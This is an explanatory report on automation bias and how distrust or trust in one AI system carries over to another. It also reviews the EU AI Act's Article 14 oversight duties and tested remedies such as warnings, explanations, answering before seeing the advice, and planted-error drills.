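Algorithm aversion usually concerns the system that made the mistake. Longoni and colleagues cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) for the finding that people who see an adviser make errors reduce their reliance on it more if it is an algorithm than if it is a human. A radiologist who ignores an accurate AI because it once missed a tumour shows algorithm aversion. If the radiologist then doubts another company's AI for the same reason, but would not doubt one colleague because of another's mistake, that is algorithmic transference. Algorithm aversion is a mistake by definition, because it means rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement, but doubts about a second system may be justified.

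Longoni and colleagues argue that their results do not come from a general dislike of algorithms, since that dislike should have remained when participants learned that the algorithms differed. This is reasonable, but other results of theirs suggest that dislike plays a part. In a study of 400 people, the gap between algorithms and humans was clear only among those who scored above 3.17 out of 5 for discomfort with new technology, and the average score was 3.41.

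In three other studies, participants said how likely they would be to apply for a public service after reading about a failure. They were more reluctant if an algorithm would handle their case, but the expected risk of another failure explained only about 24% to 30% of the difference. Some of the rest may be due to a preference for dealing with a person.

### Distrust and trust carried to another system

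If overseers carry distrust from a poor system to a better one, they may lose much of the better system's benefit. Suppose a hospital replaces an unreliable diagnostic AI with a good one. In 100 yes-or-no cases, a doctor alone would be right in 70 and the new AI in 90. They disagree in 30 cases, of which the AI is right in 25 and the doctor in 5. A doctor who accepts the AI's answer in 80% of the disagreements will make 86 correct decisions. A doctor who still distrusts AI because of the old system, and accepts the new AI's answer in only 40% of the disagreements, will make 78.

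The studies by Longoni and Manoli measured the opinions of people reading stories, so they do not show that overseers would behave this way. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) had people work with several algorithms. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), people became less willing to use unrelated algorithms after one performed poorly.

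Engineers and psychologists have studied a similar problem in machines with several automated parts. In *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez et al. (2022) distinguish component-specific trust, in which people judge each part separately, from system-wide trust, in which they treat the parts as one. For example, a driver whose cruise control fails might lose trust in just the cruise control, or also in the car's other automated features.

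Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid, one more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one overall estimate of reliability rather than judge each separately. Experience may help people judge systems individually. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that an unreliable drone did not significantly reduce experienced fighter pilots' trust in the reliable drones alongside it.

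Combining two systems' records could also lead people to trust the worse system too much. If one aid is right 95% of the time and another 65%, someone who averages them will expect both to be right 80% of the time, underrating the first and overrating the second by 15 percentage points. But people might instead give the worse aid's record more weight, and would then underrate the better aid by more than they overrate the worse one.

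Biswas and colleagues found that people's trust in an AI can carry over from one task to another. In their experiment, 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, and its accuracy differed between the tasks. People who finished one task believing that the AI was 10 points more accurate began the next expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. They changed their beliefs only about half as fast as the evidence justified, so a mistaken expectation could persist. *The Development of Overtrust* similarly suggests that people who see a machine succeed in one situation may expect it to cope with another that it cannot handle.

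No known study has directly tested whether trust in one AI transfers to a separate, worse AI as strongly as distrust transfers to a better one. Longoni and colleagues tested only failures, and Manoli and colleagues tested only wrongdoing. A direct test could have one group use an accurate AI, another use an inaccurate AI and a third use neither, then give everyone advice of mixed quality from a new, unrelated system. If the first group accepted more of the new system's wrong advice than the third group did, trust would have transferred and increased automation bias. If the second group rejected more of the new system's correct advice than the third group did, distrust would have transferred. Researchers could then compare the sizes of the two effects.

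## The EU AI Act's rule on automation bias and the remedies that have been tested

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes developers mainly responsible for helping overseers guard against automation bias. However, an overseer's trust in an AI can depend on other systems they have used or read about, which the AI's developer does not control.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as AI built into some regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the Act, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market is the "provider", and an organisation that uses it, such as a bank that buys credit-scoring software, is a "deployer".

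According to the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the law names as automation bias
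- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The second item requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not specify how much less often they should follow wrong advice as a result.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as face recognition. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The exception can therefore cover police use of face recognition, which led to the known wrongful arrests in the United States.

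The word "separately" matters because adding a busy second crew member at the same screen made no significant difference in Skitka's flight simulator. But two people who work apart can still make the same mistake. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 9% of false matches. Now suppose one false match in five is a close lookalike, and each reviewer confirms 90% of the lookalikes and 15% of the rest. Each still confirms 30% overall, but both now confirm 18% of false matches, twice as many as before.

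Article 14 does not mention overseers' own group biases. An overseer who knows about automation bias may try to question the system more, but may still question it less when it flags someone from a minority. An overseer who rejects good advice about a minority applicant because of prejudice is not showing automation bias. The article's aim of protecting fundamental rights is broad enough to cover both cases, but nothing in its list of required abilities prompts overseers to examine how they treat different groups.

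These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission's online text marks the passages that the Omnibus amended, and none are in Article 14. The Omnibus did weaken a separate duty on training, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Organisations previously had to ensure AI literacy among their staff, and now they must support its development.

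### How data protection law differs

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses a similar problem differently, by restricting decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing of their personal data.

| | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk AI systems | Solely automated decisions using personal data |
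| Who has the main duty | The provider | The organisation that controls the data, usually the deployer |
| What it requires | A system that people can oversee effectively | No such decisions, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents |
| Whether it names automation bias | Yes | No |

A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss a ruling by the EU's highest court on SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. The court asked whether the lender's final decision depended decisively on the score, even if an employee could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could count as automated under the GDPR even when the provider and deployer have met all their duties under the AI Act.

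The SCHUFA test also differs from a test of appropriate reliance. A loan officer who cannot improve on an accurate score may be right to follow it every time, and doing so would not be automation bias. But the score would still determine the outcome of every application, which is what Article 22 is meant to restrict.

### Whether the Act puts the duty in the right place

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the causes of automation bias do not match how the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. The provider controls the design of the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, the time for each case and whether staff answer for their decisions. Tiredness and the difficulty of the task also matter. A provider's well-designed warning could have no effect if the deployer gives each overseer 300 cases a day.

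Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must address any causes of it within their control. This reading is reasonable, since an overseer who has no time to check the AI's outputs has hardly received the necessary support. A court could still reject it.

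They also worry that providers will try to make people aware of automation bias just by adding a sentence about it to the manual. They think this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They would like the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to the latest research on how people use AI, including research on other biases. In July 2025, they reported that the standards bodies were still drafting the standards.

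The definition of high risk has a further gap. A provider can declare that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk if, for example, the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. No authority has to approve this declaration in advance. Article 14 then does not apply, even though automation bias may still lead people to change their assessments. A teacher might mark an essay, then reduce the mark after seeing a lower one from a system that is only supposed to check for consistency.

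### Proving that automation bias affected a decision

Even if a court accepted that providers and deployers must reduce automation bias, someone would have to prove that it had occurred. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one wrong decision is rarely enough to prove it, because the overseer might have made the same mistake without the AI.

In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students working without alerts missed nearly half of the dangerous drugs. Assuming that students who would have missed a drug unaided also missed it when the system failed to flag it, the system caused only about 37% of the misses that followed such a failure. Someone harmed by one of these misses could not show that the system was more likely than not to blame. Students rarely withheld a safe drug without a false alarm, so by the same reasoning false alarms caused about 88% of such errors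 when one appeared.

Courts will usually have no such experiment, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect them to rely on experts who review overseers' working conditions, including the information they received and the time stamps on their decisions. An official who approved 200 fraud flags at four seconds each probably did not check them. But if an official spent ten minutes on each and looked at contrary evidence without taking it in, the time stamps would not show that.

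The right decision may also be unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider treats the result as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men for interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. An overseer might still reasonably accept it, because four and three is the most even way to divide seven interviews. A court would apply discrimination law, which may give a different answer from the provider's test.

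Regulators could avoid some of these difficulties by testing the oversight process before anything goes wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on how well oversight works. Experiments are needed to show whether a warning helps overseers catch more errors, since a checklist can confirm only that the warning exists.

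### The case for the rule

The rule's vagueness has advantages. The same article covers a radiologist who has ten minutes to read a scan and a border guard who has ten seconds to check a face, so a detailed list of measures would work badly for some overseers. Researchers still disagree about what causes automation bias and what reduces it, and if the law required a remedy that later proved useless, the requirement would be hard to change.

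Placing the duty on providers is also efficient when they control the cause of the bias. If a confusing screen hides the evidence against a recommendation, the provider can fix it once for every hospital that uses the system. Awareness is only one item on the Act's list. Overseers are also protected by understanding the system's limits and being able to override it easily, so a debate focused on the word "aware" may understate their protection.

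Naming only automation bias is harder to justify. Laux and Ruschemeier found no explanation in the Act's drafting history, although the phrase was already in the Commission's first draft of April 2021. They suggest that lawmakers may have preferred people to make their own mistakes rather than hand over decisions to machines. That preference is defensible when a decision depends on values, as in sentencing, but less so in medicine, where a doctor's independence does little for a patient if the doctor rejects an AI's correct diagnosis.

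### Four conditions for effective oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, looked at practice rather than law in its *TechDispatch #2/2025*. The report adopts four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting decisions to be fair.

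Two of its examples show how oversight can fail when only some of these conditions hold. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices and could have stopped wrong ones, but their targets rewarded them for the number of notices they issued.

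Both failures could have happened even if staff had little trust in the system. An adviser in Poland might have known that a category was wrong but kept it to avoid trouble with a manager, and more awareness of automation bias would not have changed that decision.

The fourth condition comes closest to addressing group bias, but good intentions are not enough to prevent it. An examiner who wants to treat everyone fairly may still find it harder to tell apart faces from another racial group. Someone who hasn't noticed that they question the AI less often about one group has no reason to correct the habit.

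### Warnings and training

More than two decades ago, an experiment in Skitka's flight-simulator research tested something close to the awareness that Article 14 requires. Students who were taught about omission and commission errors made about a third fewer commission errors, but they still followed 43% of the wrong directives and made no fewer omission errors.

General knowledge of AI may help less. In the more recent trial that Sánchez reviewed, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had received AI-literacy training. The EDPS recommends showing overseers examples of the system's own failures, and cites research in which direct experience of failures during training reduced automation bias. Showing these failures seems more promising than general training because it can teach people which kinds of cases to check.

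Without that specific knowledge, a warning may make people reject more advice, both good and bad, as the sceptical annotators did in Beck and colleagues' experiment. If the AI is usually right when it and the overseer disagree, rejecting more of its advice causes more errors than it prevents.

These studies measured errors rather than differences between groups. In the experiment with Italian and German professionals, those who were warned about discrimination followed the discriminatory AI about as often as others followed the fair one. But nobody saw the discriminatory AI without the warning, so the warning may have had some effect. Taking an implicit association test before screening résumés moved choices towards candidates who went against racial stereotypes, but it did not detectably reduce the AI's influence.

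### Explanations

An explanation can help an overseer by making the advice easier to check or by making it more convincing, but only making it easier to check reliably protects against wrong advice.

Suppose a benefits system is wrong in 5% of cases, and an official considers a wrong decision as bad as losing 100 minutes of work. Checking is then worth up to five minutes per case. If a full check takes 12 minutes, the official will sensibly skip it. An explanation that identifies the payslip behind the system's income figure might cut the check to two minutes, which makes it worthwhile. If the explanation is just "income above the limit", the check still takes 12 minutes, and the official may feel more confident about skipping it.

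The EDPS summarises 2023 research by Vasconcelos and colleagues that fits this account. People valued explanations most when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and they had an incentive such as money. An explanation can save more effort on a hard task, and an incentive gives people more to lose from an error.

The EDPS suggests that simple explanations can also encourage overreliance. It describes a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in short written cases. Their choices were significantly less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. The wrong recommendations alone could have lowered accuracy, so confirming the explanations' effect would require a comparison with the same recommendations shown without explanations.

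In the experiments described earlier, including the 2026 study *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations tended to make people follow good advice more often, but not always because they had become better at recognising it. A regulator should therefore treat an explanation as evidence of effective oversight only if the provider has tested it with wrong outputs.

None of these studies tested whether explanations reduce group bias. Explanations could reveal discrimination by showing, for instance, that a system had counted an applicant's nationality against them. The officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal reportedly had no such information. But seeing the discrimination may not be enough, since the discriminatory AI in the Italian and German experiment openly graded applicants on gender and nationality and still had about as much influence as the fair one.

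### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. The system might ask for a first answer, delay its recommendation or show it only on request. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that slow, deliberate thinking can counteract shortcuts such as anchoring on the first suggestion. The EDPS suggests that auditors check whether overseers should record their own judgement first, which it recommends for work that is not urgent. It notes that some radiology departments already encourage this.

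The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* and the people who judged hotel reviews all answered before seeing the AI's advice, and some still switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Neither experiment can show whether answering first helps, because neither had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, and that group might have done worse.

A system that asks for written reasons only when someone overrides it could discourage corrections, just as having to enter the right figure discouraged Beck and colleagues' annotators from making them. Asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's advice avoids this problem because everyone does the extra work, whether or not they later agree with the AI. But this takes time, and Bengio and colleagues warn that people often use AI because it is convenient, so they may resist having to work without it.

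These studies tested accuracy, but choosing before seeing an AI's advice could also reduce or increase group bias. The Americans who screened résumés might have stuck with more of their even-handed choices if they had made them before seeing biased advice. But the German professionals tended to prefer Germans even without an AI, so choosing first could make them hold on to that preference when a fair AI later recommended an Italian. Neither experiment tested the effect of choosing first.

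### Planted errors and feedback

Airports already test security screeners with a technique called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of fictional weapons or other threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. It then immediately tells the screener whether they caught the threat. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends similar checks for people who oversee automated decisions. Bengio and colleagues describe a related proposal, reliance drills, in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff rely too much on an AI.

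Automation bias arises partly because people rarely see a reliable system fail, a cause that this method addresses and warnings do not. If a system is wrong once in 100 cases and the organisation plants two more errors, overseers will encounter three times as many errors. They will also learn about mistakes they would otherwise never have discovered. However, the EDPS gives no figures for how many more threats screeners catch because of the technique, and success with X-ray images would not guarantee success with loan files.

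Planting errors takes up overseers' time with false cases, and may lead them to reject good advice because they suspect a test. The organisation must also make sure that a planted recommendation never affects a real person. A hospital, for example, could use old scans with known diagnoses and remove them from the queue before anyone acted on them as current cases.

When the organisation plants an error, it also knows that the advice was wrong, which courts and researchers often do not. To compare mistakes made with and without advice, it could show the same files to other overseers without the advice.

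Airport tests of this kind measure whether screeners notice threats, not whether they treat groups differently. To test for group bias, an employer could plant the same wrong recommendation in matched files that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare how often overseers catch it. If overseers missed 20% of wrong rejections for one group and 30% for another, the employer would need about 290 planted files per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twenty overseers could review all 580 files if each saw 29, but the results would only show a bias across the office, not which overseers had it.
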